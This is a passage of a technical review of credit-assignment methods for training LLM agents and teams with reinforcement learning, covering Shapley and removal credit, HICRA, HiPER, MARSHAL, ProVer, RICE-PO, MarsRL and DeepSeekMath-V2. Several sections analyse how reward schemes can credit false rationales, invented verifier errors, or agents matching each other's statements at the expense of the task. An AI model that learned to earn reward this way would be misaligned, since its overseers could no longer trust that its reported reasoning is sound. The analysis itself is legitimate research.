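Removing one agent at a time can miss a contribution that two agents both make. Suppose two agents each supply the same lemma, and the team completes a proof if it has that lemma and fails otherwise. Without the first agent, the team still has the lemma from the second, so the first agent's marginal contribution is 1 − 1 = 0. The same is true of the second agent, so neither gets credit for the lemma even though the proof depends on it.

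The Shapley value deals with this by adding the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each adds on joining:

| Order of joining | First agent adds | Second agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 1 | 0 |
| Second, then first | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The opposite error occurs when the proof needs two different lemmas and each agent supplies one. Removing either agent makes the team fail, so each gets a credit of 1, and the credits add up to twice the team's reward. Each agent's Shapley value is again one half.

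The duplicate case is well known. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes it for parts of a neural network, and *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves that attempts following the same reasoning path share its value equally. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a team in which every agent had an identical clone. Removing one agent at a time gave no agent any credit, because its clone could still do the same work.

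The Shapley value isn't necessarily the better training signal, because dividing a reward fairly can mean crediting an agent for work the team didn't need. If the second agent always supplies the lemma, the first agent's copy makes no difference to the team, and a credit of zero is correct. If the second agent supplies it only 90% of the time, the first agent's average credit for supplying it is 0.1, which is exactly what its copy adds.

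The Shapley value rewards copying, which removal discourages. In the table above, an agent that supplies the lemma alone gets a Shapley credit of 1, and a teammate that contributes nothing gets 0. If the teammate starts copying the lemma, it takes half of the credit. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, November 2025) overlooks this. It proposes a training framework based on the Shapley value, which hasn't been tested, and argues that the framework discourages agents from duplicating one another's work because a duplicate earns almost nothing.

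Yang and colleagues describe how to compute the values for a team of language models. For each subset of the agents, the framework replays the original run up to the first turn of a missing agent. From there, the agents in the subset write their messages again, while each missing agent outputs nothing or is replaced by a fixed model. A team of three has 8 subsets and a team of ten has 1,024, so they suggest sampling some of the orders in which agents can join the team instead. A judge then divides each agent's credit among its messages according to whether they advanced or worked against that agent's overall contribution, which is different from whether they were correct.

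For failed runs, where there is no reward to divide, Yang and colleagues instead propose finding the first harmful message by binary search, repeatedly checking whether the run was still on track at the midpoint of the part left to search. This works reliably only if a run that has gone wrong stays wrong. But the framework also allows later agents to repair errors, and a repaired error could lead the search to the wrong message.

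### Shapley in name and in practice

SHARP, the method from *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), is also named after the Shapley value. It calculates a worker's credit by masking that worker's part of the run and subtracting the new result from the original. A survey of the field describes SHARP as sampling subsets of the team, but the formula removes only one worker at a time. In the lemma example, it would give both workers zero credit. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero, so this part of the reward doesn't penalize the planner for delegating a task that does harm.

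SHARP adds these credits to a shared reward for the final answer and a reward for valid tool calls. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it averaged 32.6% on four benchmarks of multi-step questions, compared with 30.8% for MATPO, a similar system with only a shared reward. On MuSiQue, one of the four benchmarks, accuracy was 47.0% without removal credit, 47.6% with credit for the planner alone, 48.0% with credit for the workers alone and 50.8% with both.

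After training, 13% of the workers had a positive credit and 4% a negative one. Removing any one of the other 83% left the result unchanged. Some were probably useless and others duplicated a teammate's work, but removing one worker at a time doesn't distinguish these cases.

The most detailed measurements of how much this matters come from an advertising system. Cheng and colleagues' method, CASI, trains a model that writes five search queries at once. The system pools the ads they find and runs an auction, which gives one value for the whole set. If each query added a fixed amount to that value, removal and the Shapley value would give each query exactly the same credit. With four or more queries that interact, the two can differ, and testing only each query alone, the full set, and the set without each query is not enough to calculate the Shapley value.

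To see how often queries interact, Cheng and colleagues replayed the auction for all 31 non-empty subsets of the five queries on 1,200 requests. In 64% of pairs, the two queries were worth less together than the sum of their separate contributions, which usually means they overlap. In 7% they were worth more, and in 28% they did not interact.

The auction is too slow to run for every subset during training, so CASI uses a faster model to estimate the values. Cheng and colleagues compared credits based on these estimates with Shapley values from real auction replays. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical proportions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The median similarity was 0.42 when the credits used estimates for all 31 subsets, 0.39 when they tested each query alone, and 0.23 when they removed one query at a time.

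Part of that gap comes from the fast model's estimates rather than the removal rule. The model was much worse at judging what a query adds to four others (0.13, even when compared with the same quantity in the auction) than at judging what a query achieves alone (0.50), and removal depends entirely on the harder estimate. With a different estimator, testing each query alone was as good as using every subset.

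Over five runs per method, training with Shapley credits raised the average value of a set of queries from 60.3 to 66.7. The average fell to 55.0 when each query was credited with the value it had alone, and to 43.3 with a shared reward. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model with removal credits, so these results don't show how removal would have compared.

CASI needs 31 estimates per set instead of 6, which is practical because the queries don't depend on one another and the system can save each query's results. But in a reasoning pipeline, every agent reads the earlier messages, so the remaining agents would have to write new messages for most subsets.

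### An invalid argument can earn full credit

Even more exact credit would not separate sound reasoning from a plausible justification. Suppose the solver in the running example about 2 and 5 fails on its own, and the planner writes that the answer is 40 because shares like these can always be multiplied. The rule is false, but the solver copies the number and the team succeeds. Removing the message turns this success into a failure, so the message gets the maximum credit of +1.

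A sound message can earn less. The table compares four messages, again with rewards of 1 and 0.

| Planner's message | Team's success rate with it | Solver's success rate alone | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rule, with the answer 40 | 100% | 0% | +1 |
| Sound method, without the answer | 80% | 0% | +0.8 |
| Sound method, for a solver that doesn't need it | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| False claim that misleads a capable solver | 0% | 100% | −1 |

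With a weak solver, training on these credits would favor the false rule over the sound method, because a solver that copies an answer has no chance to make mistakes. With a strong solver, the sound method would earn no credit. Removal does penalize the false claim in the last row. Its real advantage as a test of reasoning is that it can expose arguments that mislead a teammate. But the penalty is for the harm an argument does, so a harmless false argument receives none.

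The Shapley value doesn't distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones either. If the planner and the solver each fail alone but succeed together, each gets half the credit, even if the planner's argument is invalid. All of these credits depend only on the team's final results with and without certain messages, so two messages that lead to the same results get the same credit, regardless of the arguments they contain. If a judge rather than an answer checker scores the final result, the same subtraction measures the message's influence on the judge's verdict.

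Forbidding the planner to state the answer would remove the easiest way to earn credit without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues did something close to this when they told ReMA's meta-thinking agent to leave the final calculation to its partner. A planner that couldn't state the answer would have to give the solver a usable method, and false methods usually lead to wrong answers. But the false rule in rollout B is also a usable method, and it would still earn the planner full credit if the solver couldn't start without it.

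## Training experiments: separate credit for decisions and for their rationales

Removing a message tests everything in it at once, so a planner's decision to multiply the shares and its reason for doing so still receive the same credit. This problem remains when separate agents handle planning and reasoning, as in Dr. MAMR, because each agent can still make a decision and argue for it in one message. Several training methods divide a run into smaller parts and give each part its own advantage. Most train a single agent, but a team's run could be divided in the same ways.

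### What a change in the chance of success can measure

C3 credits a whole message with the change it makes in the chance of success, estimated by running the pipeline repeatedly. The same calculation works for part of a message:

credit = chance of success after the text − chance of success before it

Suppose the planner and solver have a 40% chance of solving the problem about 2 and 5 before the planner writes anything, and a 70% chance once it has decided to multiply the shares. The planner then gives its reason, which is either the sound one or the false rule that shares like these can always be multiplied. The solver does the same calculation in both cases.

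| Text | Chance before | Chance after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to multiply the shares | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| Sound rationale for it | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| False rationale for it | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

This improves on a flat reward, which would reinforce the false rule in every successful run. But the sound rationale gets no credit either, because a rationale gets credit only if it changes what happens next. If the false rule led the solver into a later mistake that lowered the chance of success to 60%, its credit would be −0.1.

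Credit also depends on the order of the text. Reasoning models usually write their rationale before their decision. Suppose the planner starts with either rationale and then always chooses to multiply. The chance of success rises from 40% to 70% during the rationale, so either rationale gets +0.3 and the decision gets 0. Even the rationale with the false rule gets full credit, because it leads to a good decision.

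### Planning phrases and execution: HICRA

The simplest split sorts the words of a solution into planning and execution. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes HICRA, a method for single models that gives extra credit to planning tokens. These are the tokens in common phrases that steer a solution, such as "let's try a different approach". All other tokens, including those in calculations, count as execution.

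To find the phrases, the researchers collected sequences of three to five words from a large set of successful solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. They kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. Selecting the tokens the model was most uncertain about would have been simpler, but fewer than 10% of those were planning tokens.

HICRA starts from a version of the GRPO advantage that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and changes it only for planning tokens:

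advantage of a planning token = A + 0.2 × |A|

If half of the rollouts succeed, the advantage A is +0.5 for a success and −0.5 for a failure. HICRA changes these values to +0.6 and −0.4 for planning tokens. A planning phrase that appears equally often in successes and failures would average zero under GRPO but averages +0.1 under HICRA. HICRA therefore makes such phrases more common even if they have no effect on the result. This is partly deliberate, because HICRA is meant to make the model explore more strategies.

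HICRA makes the split by wording rather than by what the words contribute. If a model writes "we can use the fact that shares can always be multiplied", the opening phrase gets the bonus and the false claim counts as execution. HICRA doesn't estimate whether the decision was good or whether the reason for it was true.

It does seem to raise accuracy. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

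| Model | GRPO | HICRA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 44.6% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode off | 65.9% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 72.7% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 22.5% | 23.0% |

HICRA also beat GRPO on a fifth language model, Qwen2.5-7B. However, four of HICRA's six scores on that model are identical to those listed for another method, ORZ, so someone may have copied them by mistake.

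Wang and colleagues explain the gains by arguing that models soon master routine steps and are then held back by their planning. They had GPT-4o sort failed solutions by cause, and planning and strategy errors fell more during training than other errors. This is reasonable evidence that plans matter, but the analysis covers only failed solutions, so it misses false rules that led to right answers.

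### Switching, subgoals and actions: HiPER

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a single agent state its decisions separately. On every turn, the agent writes whether it will keep its current subgoal or switch to another, then the subgoal itself, then one action. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, one agent had to cool a cup. It chose finding and cooling a cup as its subgoal, kept that subgoal while searching three countertops, and switched to a new one once it had the cup.

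Each of the three parts gets its own advantage, computed using a value model that predicts the remaining reward, as in PPO. An action gets credit for improvements in the prediction after it, until the current subgoal ends. A subgoal gets credit for the improvement between when the agent chooses it and the next switch, plus improvements under later subgoals at a reduced weight.

The switching decision depends on two predictions for the same moment, H if the agent chooses a new subgoal and L if it continues with the old one:

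credit for switching = (1 − chance of switching) × (H − L)

credit for keeping = −(chance of switching) × (H − L)

Suppose H is 0.7, L is 0.4, and the agent switches 25% of the time. Switching then gets a credit of 0.75 × 0.3 = +0.225, and keeping gets −0.25 × 0.3 = −0.075, so the agent learns to switch more often in similar situations.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER succeeded on 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The best earlier method, GiGPO, which compares actions that different rollouts took in the same state, reached 90.8% and 75.2%. But HiPER changed the agent's instructions as well as the credit. Peng and colleagues separated the two effects on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

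| Training method | What the agent writes each turn | Success |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reasoning, then an action | 68.2% |
| PPO | Switch or keep, subgoal, action | 81.3% |
| GiGPO | Reasoning, then an action | 86.7% |
| GiGPO | Switch or keep, subgoal, action | 91.1% |
| HiPER | Switch or keep, subgoal, action | 95.3% |
| HiPER without a penalty for keeping | Switch or keep, subgoal, action | 76.6% |

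About half of HiPER's lead over ordinary GiGPO comes from the format. The last row casts more doubt on the claim that separate credit explains the rest. HiPER applies a small penalty whenever the agent keeps its subgoal, because otherwise the agent may keep one subgoal for the whole run. Without this penalty, HiPER does worse than PPO with the same format, so separate credit helps here only when combined with a rule that pushes the agent to make new decisions.

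Accurate credit also depends on accurate predictions from the value model. When the researchers replaced that model with a half-billion-parameter one, overall success fell from 95.3% to 87.5%. On tasks that require finding and placing two objects, it fell from 91.3% to 39.3%.

HiPER can't assign credit to a rationale because its agent states a subgoal and an action but no reason for either. PPO and GiGPO both improved when their written reasoning was removed, which suggests that, for household tasks, a clear record of the current subgoal helps more than writing out new reasoning every turn.

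### One advantage per turn in a game: MARSHAL

Games between two players raise the question of credit across agents as well. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, trained a single four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, to play both sides of three games. These were tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Each turn gets its own advantage:

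advantage of a turn = rewards from this turn to the end − average of such sums for the same role

Each role needs its own average because some roles are easier. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.4 and the second averages −0.4. A draw has a reward of 0, so subtracting each role's average gives the first player −0.4 and the second player +0.4. With one average for both roles, each player would get 0, although a draw is a better result for the second player.

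MARSHAL adds up the rewards before comparing them with an average. *DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO for process rewards does the reverse, so the credit for a winning game's opening move can depend on the game's length. Suppose the average reward per turn is 0.25 and a win gives a reward of 1 on the last turn. If we subtract the average from each turn's reward and then add up the results, ignoring the standard deviation, the opening move of a four-turn win gets 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0. The opening move of an eight-turn win gets 1 − 8 × 0.25 = −1. Adding up the rewards first gives both opening moves the same credit.

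In tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, though, players receive the game's reward only at the end. All of a player's turns in one game therefore have almost the same sum of future rewards, differing only by small rewards for correct formatting and penalties for length. A brilliant move and a blunder in the same won game get nearly equal credit. In Hanabi, by contrast, the team earns a point whenever someone plays a card successfully, so a turn gets no credit for points scored before it.

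Removing one part of the method at a time also gave mixed results. The model trained on Hanabi scored 55.6 in that game with the full method, 53.2 without separate credit for turns and 52.5 without separate averages for roles. But the model trained on Kuhn poker scored higher as first player without separate credit for turns, at 92.5 compared with 79.0 for the full method.

The training as a whole was more clearly useful. A model trained on all three games did 28.7% better at Leduc hold'em, a harder poker game that it had not practiced. Yuan and colleagues also put this model into existing teams and tested the teams on seven mathematics and question-answering benchmarks without further training. Average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 76.0% in a debating team and from 79.1% to 82.2% in a cooperative one, compared with a rise from 60.7% to 62.8% for the model working alone. So the model may have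 learned something about working with others in addition to general reasoning. Playing against itself was probably important, since a model that learned Kuhn poker against a fixed expert scored zero in all five other games.

A turn in MARSHAL includes both the player's reasoning and its move, and both receive the same advantage. In one game of Hanabi, the model's reasoning included a guess that a teammate's hint might mean it should play a certain card. Training reinforces this guess if the rewards that follow are above average, whether or not the teammate intended the hint that way.

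### Scoring beliefs about the other player: Strat-Reasoner

*Strat-Reasoner* checks such guesses. It trains two agents, one for each role, on the same three games. It keeps MARSHAL's comparison of future rewards with the average for the role and adds a score for what each player believes about the other. These beliefs involve recursive reasoning, in which a player considers what the opponent thinks the player will do.

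After thinking freely, a player fills in a short form with its own intent and three beliefs. During training, the system can see both players' forms, so it can compare these beliefs with what the opponent wrote and did:

| The player's belief | What the judge compares it with |
|---|---|
| What the opponent was trying to do last turn | The intent the opponent wrote down that turn |
| What the opponent expects the player to do now | The prediction the opponent wrote down last turn |
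| What the opponent will do next | The opponent's next action |

A copy of the untrained model acts as judge and rates each match from 0 to 1. In one tic-tac-toe example, a player believed that its opponent wanted to prevent a diagonal, and the opponent had written that it was placing an X to block one. The judge rated this match 0.90, and five other models rated it between 0.85 and 1.00. If the other two beliefs scored 0.5 and 1.0, the turn's score would be the average of the three, 0.8.

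To turn the score into an advantage, the player writes two versions of each turn from the same position, and the method normalizes their scores as GRPO does. The full advantage is:

advantage = advantage from future rewards + 0.2 × advantage from beliefs

With only two versions, normalizing discards the size of the difference between their scores. Scores of 0.81 and 0.80 become +1 and −1, just as scores of 1 and 0 do. Equal scores give no signal. Also, only one of the two versions continues the game. If they chose different moves, the judge compares both predictions with the opponent's reply to the move actually played. A sensible prediction about the other move may therefore count as wrong.

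Strat-Reasoner's reported average improvement of 22.1% is relative to the same model before training, across three training games and three harder ones. That figure includes all the gains from reinforcement learning, so MARSHAL is a more useful baseline. The published scores average 63.2 for the untrained model, 72.5 for MARSHAL and 77.1 for Strat-Reasoner. The gain over MARSHAL is about 6% overall, with 9% on the training games and 3% on the harder ones. Some of that gain may come from using a specialized agent for each role.

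The belief score does appear to matter in Hanabi, where training without it failed to beat the baselines. More of it isn't always better:

| Weight on beliefs | Best average score during training | Final average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 2.15 |
| 0.2 | 2.38 | 2.37 |
| 0.3 | 2.32 | 1.81 |

(The maximum is 4.) At the highest weight, the agents began neglecting the game to match each other's statements. This fits Sobotka and colleagues' finding that better beliefs don't reliably produce better choices.

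Strat-Reasoner comes closer than the other methods here to evaluating reasoning itself, because it can penalize a false belief even in a game the player wins. However, the judge scores only the belief, not the reason the player must give for it. A player that correctly guesses the opponent's intent from a misreading of the board therefore gets a full score. The score also depends partly on what the opponent wrote about its intent, which may not be the actual reason for its move.

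### Testing a decision before crediting it: ProVer

HiPER uses a value model to predict whether a decision will help. Researchers can also test this by running the agent again, but doing so at every step takes a lot of compute. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore test only one part of a run. Their method, ProVer, trains a single agent in three stages.

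A judge reads all of a successful run and short previews of failed runs on the same task. It can search the failed runs and open any part of them. It looks for difficulties that recurred in the failures, then picks the consecutive turns of the successful run that seem to have avoided or solved them.

ProVer then restores the situation just before those turns and lets the agent continue several times, and does the same from just after them. If 4 of 10 continuations succeed when started before the turns and 7 of 10 succeed when started after them, the estimated credit is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. In the last stage, ProVer adds a multiple of this number to the GRPO advantage of every token the agent wrote during those turns. It ignores estimates that are zero or negative.

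The judge's opinion therefore determines which turns are tested but not how much credit they get. This partly protects training from a judge biased toward confident prose. Suppose the chosen turns make no difference and the agent succeeds half the time from either point. With ten continuations from each point, chance alone would produce a positive estimate 41% of the time. Because ProVer counts negative estimates as zero, the average estimate would be about +0.09 instead of zero. The kinds of turns the judge tends to pick will therefore get a little credit on average even if they are useless.

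Discarding negative estimates also means that if the chosen turns lowered the chance of success and the agent recovered later, those turns keep the positive advantage of the successful run. ProVer leaves failed runs unchanged, so a good decision in a failed run still gets the full penalty.

Jung and colleagues tested ProVer on ALFWorld, WebShop and a question-answering task with a search tool. Its average result was higher than GRPO's by a relative 9.9% with a two-billion-parameter model and 7.1% with a four-billion-parameter model. The baselines make these gains more convincing than most results in this area. ProVer also had a better average than GRPO with the same number of extra rollouts, so more sampling alone doesn't explain the gain. It beat both a method that tests segments with fixed boundaries and CriticSearch, which used the same underlying model as ProVer's judge but turned the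 model's verdicts on individual actions directly into credit.

ProVer closely resembles the worked case at the start of this section, but it can place a boundary only between turns, and a turn may contain both reasoning and an action. If the agent gives a false reason and then makes an excellent choice in the same turn, the test measures them together and the bonus rewards both.

### From a search query back to the reasoning: RICE-PO

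*RICE-PO* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) divides credit within a single turn. It trains a single agent to look for documents over several rounds. In each round, the agent reasons about what is still missing, then writes a summary that serves as the next search query. A search engine can score the query directly, but not the reasoning behind it. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

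For each question, RICE-PO picks the four summaries the model was most uncertain about. For each one, it returns to the point before the preceding reasoning and has the model write five new versions of both the reasoning and the summary. Each summary gets an advantage based on how its score compares with the others. The preceding reasoning gets the same advantage only if the versions pass two tests.

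The influence test checks whether different reasoning led to different results. To pass, the six scores must have a variance of at least 0.05. If three summaries score 0.8 and three score 0.2, the variance is 0.09 and the test passes. It fails if all six score between 0.45 and 0.55, because the choice of reasoning made little difference.

The stability test checks whether the difference lasts. RICE-PO continues each version to the last round and measures how much its score changes along the way. The variance of these changes must be at most 0.03. If all six versions improve by 0.1, the variance is zero and the test passes. If the three weak versions catch up to the strong ones, which stay at 0.8, the variance is 0.09 and the test fails. The early advantage didn't affect the final scores, so the reasoning shouldn't get credit for it.

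If either test fails, the reasoning still gets the advantage of the whole run, as in GRPO. A successful run therefore reinforces even reasoning that had no detectable influence.

A more basic weakness of the influence test is that every new version contains both new reasoning and a new summary, so the scores can vary just because the model words its queries differently each time. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, one would have to write several summaries from the same reasoning and check whether the scores vary less than they do across different reasoning. Single-model tests that alter a chain of thought and check whether the answer changes isolate the reasoning more strictly.

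On BRIGHT, a set of 12 search tasks that require reasoning, RICE-PO averaged 27.5 out of 100 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GRPO averaged 25.0, and Tree-GRPO, the best of the other methods, averaged 26.0. With a four-billion-parameter model, the gap was smaller: RICE-PO averaged 37.8 and GRPO 36.4. Using the two tests to decide when to pass the summary's credit back gave a higher average than always passing it back, never passing it back, or choosing at random.

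These gains depend heavily on the settings. The table shows results for the smaller model.

| Summaries tested per question | New versions of each | Minimum variance for influence | Maximum variance for stability | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 27.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 21.1 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 21.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 23.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 24.1 |
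| 4 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 24.8 |

Every row except the top one is below GRPO's 25.0. The settings in the last two rows make the tests easier to pass, and results plausibly fell because more reasoning got credit it didn't deserve. The drop from testing eight summaries instead of four is harder to explain. It lowered the score by 6 points, more than twice the gain over GRPO. Li and colleagues chose the thresholds on separate validation data, which is good practice. But with results this sensitive to the settings, it would take repeated training runs to show that the two tests cause the improvement.

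### What a false rationale earns

None of these methods would reliably detect the planner's false rule. The table shows what each would do with a false reason for a good decision in a successful run.

| Method | Agents | Credit for the false reason |
|---|---|---|
| HICRA | One | Same as the rest of the run, with a bonus for any stock planning phrases |
| HiPER | One | None, because the agent writes no reasons |
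| MARSHAL | Two players | Same as the move |
| Strat-Reasoner | Two players | Same as the move, adjusted for the accuracy of beliefs about the opponent |
| ProVer | One | Same as the action, including any bonus |
| RICE-PO | One | Same as the search query if both tests succeed, otherwise same as the whole run |

HiPER and ProVer evaluate decisions fairly well. RICE-PO evaluates whether the reasoning influenced a decision. Strat-Reasoner is the only one of the four that compares part of the reasoning with something other than the result. It can do this because an opponent's next move soon becomes known, whereas a mathematical argument has no similarly convenient check.

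More continuations wouldn't help either, because the false rule is as useful as the sound reason on this problem. They differ on other problems. With 4 and 6 as the divisors, the false rule still leads the solver to multiply, which gives a wrong count, while the sound reason doesn't. A trainer could therefore keep the decision fixed, give each rationale to a solver along with a problem like this one, and credit the rationale for the solver's success there. This would come closer to measuring soundness than any of the six methods does. But it requires problems on which the bad reasons fail, and to choose them, someone has to suspect what is wrong with the reasons.

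## Training experiments: checking each role against a known answer

When the correct answer is known, a trainer can check each agent's work before the whole team has finished. Consider a pipeline where one agent solves a problem (the solver), another looks for errors (the verifier) and a third revises the solution (the reviser). The trainer can compare the solver's and reviser's answers with the known answer, and can also use it to check the verifier's verdict on the solver's answer. Each agent can then be rewarded for its own work, without rerunning the team to estimate each agent's contribution.

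### MALT: labels from a search tree

*MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early method, trained these three roles separately but still relied on the last answer. It started with three copies of Llama 3.1 8B. For each problem, the generator wrote three solutions, the verifier wrote three critiques of each solution, and the refiner wrote three final solutions from each critique, for a total of 27 complete runs.

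A final solution had a value of 1 if its answer was right and 0 if not. A critique's value was the average value of the three final solutions that followed it, and a first solution's value was the average value of its three critiques. Outputs with values above 0.5 became good examples, and the rest became bad ones. All three agents learned to imitate their good examples, and the verifier and refiner also learned to prefer good examples to bad ones.

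With a majority vote over three runs, the trained team solved 57.25% of the problems from MATH and the untrained team solved 53.5%. Without the vote, the trained team solved 52.25% and the untrained team 51.75%, so training alone helped little.

The label on a critique depends on what the refiner does next, not on whether the criticism is true. Suppose the first solution is correct and the verifier invents an error. If the refiner still gets the right answer in two of its three attempts, the false critique is labeled a good example.

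### The false bug report: MarsRL

Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) build their method in *MarsRL* around the following case. The solver gives a correct solution, but the verifier agent reports a bug that doesn't exist. The corrector rewrites the solution in response, and the new version is also correct. A shared reward depends only on the final answer, so the verifier agent gets a positive reward for its mistake.

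MarsRL instead applies a separate rule to each role:

- The solver earns a reward if its answer matches the reference answer.
- The corrector earns a reward if its revised answer matches the reference answer.
- The verifier agent earns a reward if it accepts a solution with the right answer or reports an error in a solution with a wrong one.

The table compares the two kinds of reward for the verifier agent, using assumed success rates for the corrector. If the verifier agent reports no error, the run ends with the solver's answer.

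| Solver's answer | Verifier agent's report | Corrector's success rate | Average shared reward | Reward in MarsRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No error | – | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Invented error | 90% | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right, for a false reason | The false reason | 90% | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wrong | No error | – | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Real error | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong | Invented error | 20% | 0.2 | 1 |

In this pipeline, the shared reward never favors the wrong verdict on average, because accepting a right answer guarantees success and accepting a wrong one guarantees failure. But inventing an error in a right answer may lower the expected reward by only 0.1 if the corrector usually restores the answer, and training may need many rollouts to detect so small a difference. MarsRL makes the difference in reward between right and wrong verdicts as large as possible every time.

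It also loses an advantage of the shared reward. When the solver is wrong, the shared reward favors reporting a real error over an invented one, because a real error helps the corrector more. In MarsRL, both earn 1. *MRC-MMAgent* partly keeps the link between reward and successful correction. Its correction reward is highest when a wrong answer gets fixed, and it gives partial credit when the inspector rightly rejects an answer but the solver fails to fix it.

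The third row is worse. If the solver reaches 40 by the false rule that shares can always be multiplied, a verifier agent that objects to the rule loses its reward, because 40 is the right answer. This could happen often, since about half of the right answers in Guo and colleagues' study of 2025 models came from unsound reasoning. This reward rule therefore trains a verifier agent to predict the answer checker's result rather than check the argument.

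### Which solutions the critics practice on

MarsRL trains one model in every role. A training run has up to five turns, one for the solver and then two each for the verifier agent and the corrector. The solver writes eight solutions to each problem. Every later agent takes two of the previous agent's outputs and writes eight responses to each, so GRPO always compares responses to the same text.

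Liu and colleagues tried three ways of choosing those two outputs: at random, in equal numbers of good and bad, or with an adaptive rule that gives the verifier agent wrong solutions first and the corrector reports of real errors first. The adaptive rule produced the best team on AIME 2025 and the verifier agent that was best at detecting errors. However, it may give the corrector little practice at resisting false reports, which is the problem that motivated the method.

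The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, and each score is an average over 32 attempts at the benchmark:

| Roles trained | AIME 2025, solver alone | AIME 2025, team | BeyondAIME, solver alone | BeyondAIME, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 85.6% | 64.9% | 63.3% |
| Solver | 89.5% | 90.8% | 67.3% | 66.0% |
| Verifier agent and corrector | 90.4% | 91.7% | 69.0% | 71.1% |
| All | 91.1% | 93.3% | 70.2% | 73.8% |

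Before training, the team did slightly worse than its solver did alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with a similar arrangement, but Liu and colleagues found that most of the open models they tried were too poor at finding and fixing errors to benefit.

In the paper's main result, the score on AIME 2025 rises from 86.5% for the untrained solver alone to 93.3% for the fully trained team, and the score on BeyondAIME rises from 64.9% to 73.8%. The trained solver working alone achieves more than half of each gain. Adding the verifier agent and corrector raises the scores by another 2.2 points on AIME 2025 and 3.6 on BeyondAIME.

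Training only the verifier and corrector improved the solver more than training the solver did. Liu and colleagues suggest the model learned to reason at greater length. Its checks and corrections grew from about 5,000 tokens to 30,000, and its solutions from 19,000 to 28,000. The corrector's reward also depends on reaching the right answer, so training it partly trains the model to solve problems.

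Pairing the critics with other solvers gives better evidence that they became useful. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 86.2% on AIME 2025 alone, 88.3% when it also acted as its own verifier and corrector, and 91.2% with the trained verifier and corrector. But Liu and colleagues didn't train a team with a shared reward, so their results don't show how much the separate rewards helped.

### Checking whether the reported errors exist: DeepSeekMath-V2

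A verifier agent that knows only that a solution is wrong can invent an error and still give the right verdict. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) address this problem for mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. They had experts give a proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound overall but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. An expert would mark down the false multiplication rule even in a solution that reached 40, so these scores avoid the problem in the table's third row.

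The verifier reads a proof, lists its errors and predicts the expert's score. In the initial version, its reward depended on a correctly formatted response and on this quantity:

score accuracy = 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

If a proof deserves 0 and the verifier predicts 0, score accuracy is 1 even if every error on its list is imaginary. Shao and colleagues therefore added what they call meta-verification. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those ratings. It judges whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score. The full reward is:

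verifier's reward = format × score accuracy × quality of the analysis

The formula multiplies its parts, so an accurate score can't make up for a worthless analysis. The analysis that listed imaginary errors now gets no reward because its quality rating is 0.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores were as accurate as before. Evaluating only the scores would have missed this change. However, the meta-verifier that supplied the reward also measured the improvement, so some of the rise may reflect analyses that fit its scoring biases.

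The verifier then served as the reward for a model that writes proofs. This generator also had to assess its own proof, and its reward, again for correctly formatted responses, combined the two:

generator's reward = 0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × score accuracy of the self-assessment × quality of the self-assessment

A failed proof receives 0.24 if the generator accurately explains what is wrong with it and 0 if the generator claims complete success. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. But the verifier now supplies the proof's score, so a flawed proof that the verifier wrongly accepts can also receive 1.

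As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find and slow to label by hand. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyze each proof many times and counted a reported error only if a majority of meta-verifications confirmed it. A proof got the lowest score supported by enough confirmed analyses, or 1 if no reported error was confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

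With a large search that checked each candidate proof 64 times, the final model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts, rather than the model's own verifier, graded these proofs, so the results are good evidence that the whole system can produce sound arguments. Shao and colleagues don't report results for a generator trained without meta-verification, so how much it contributed is unknown.

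### What happened in 2026

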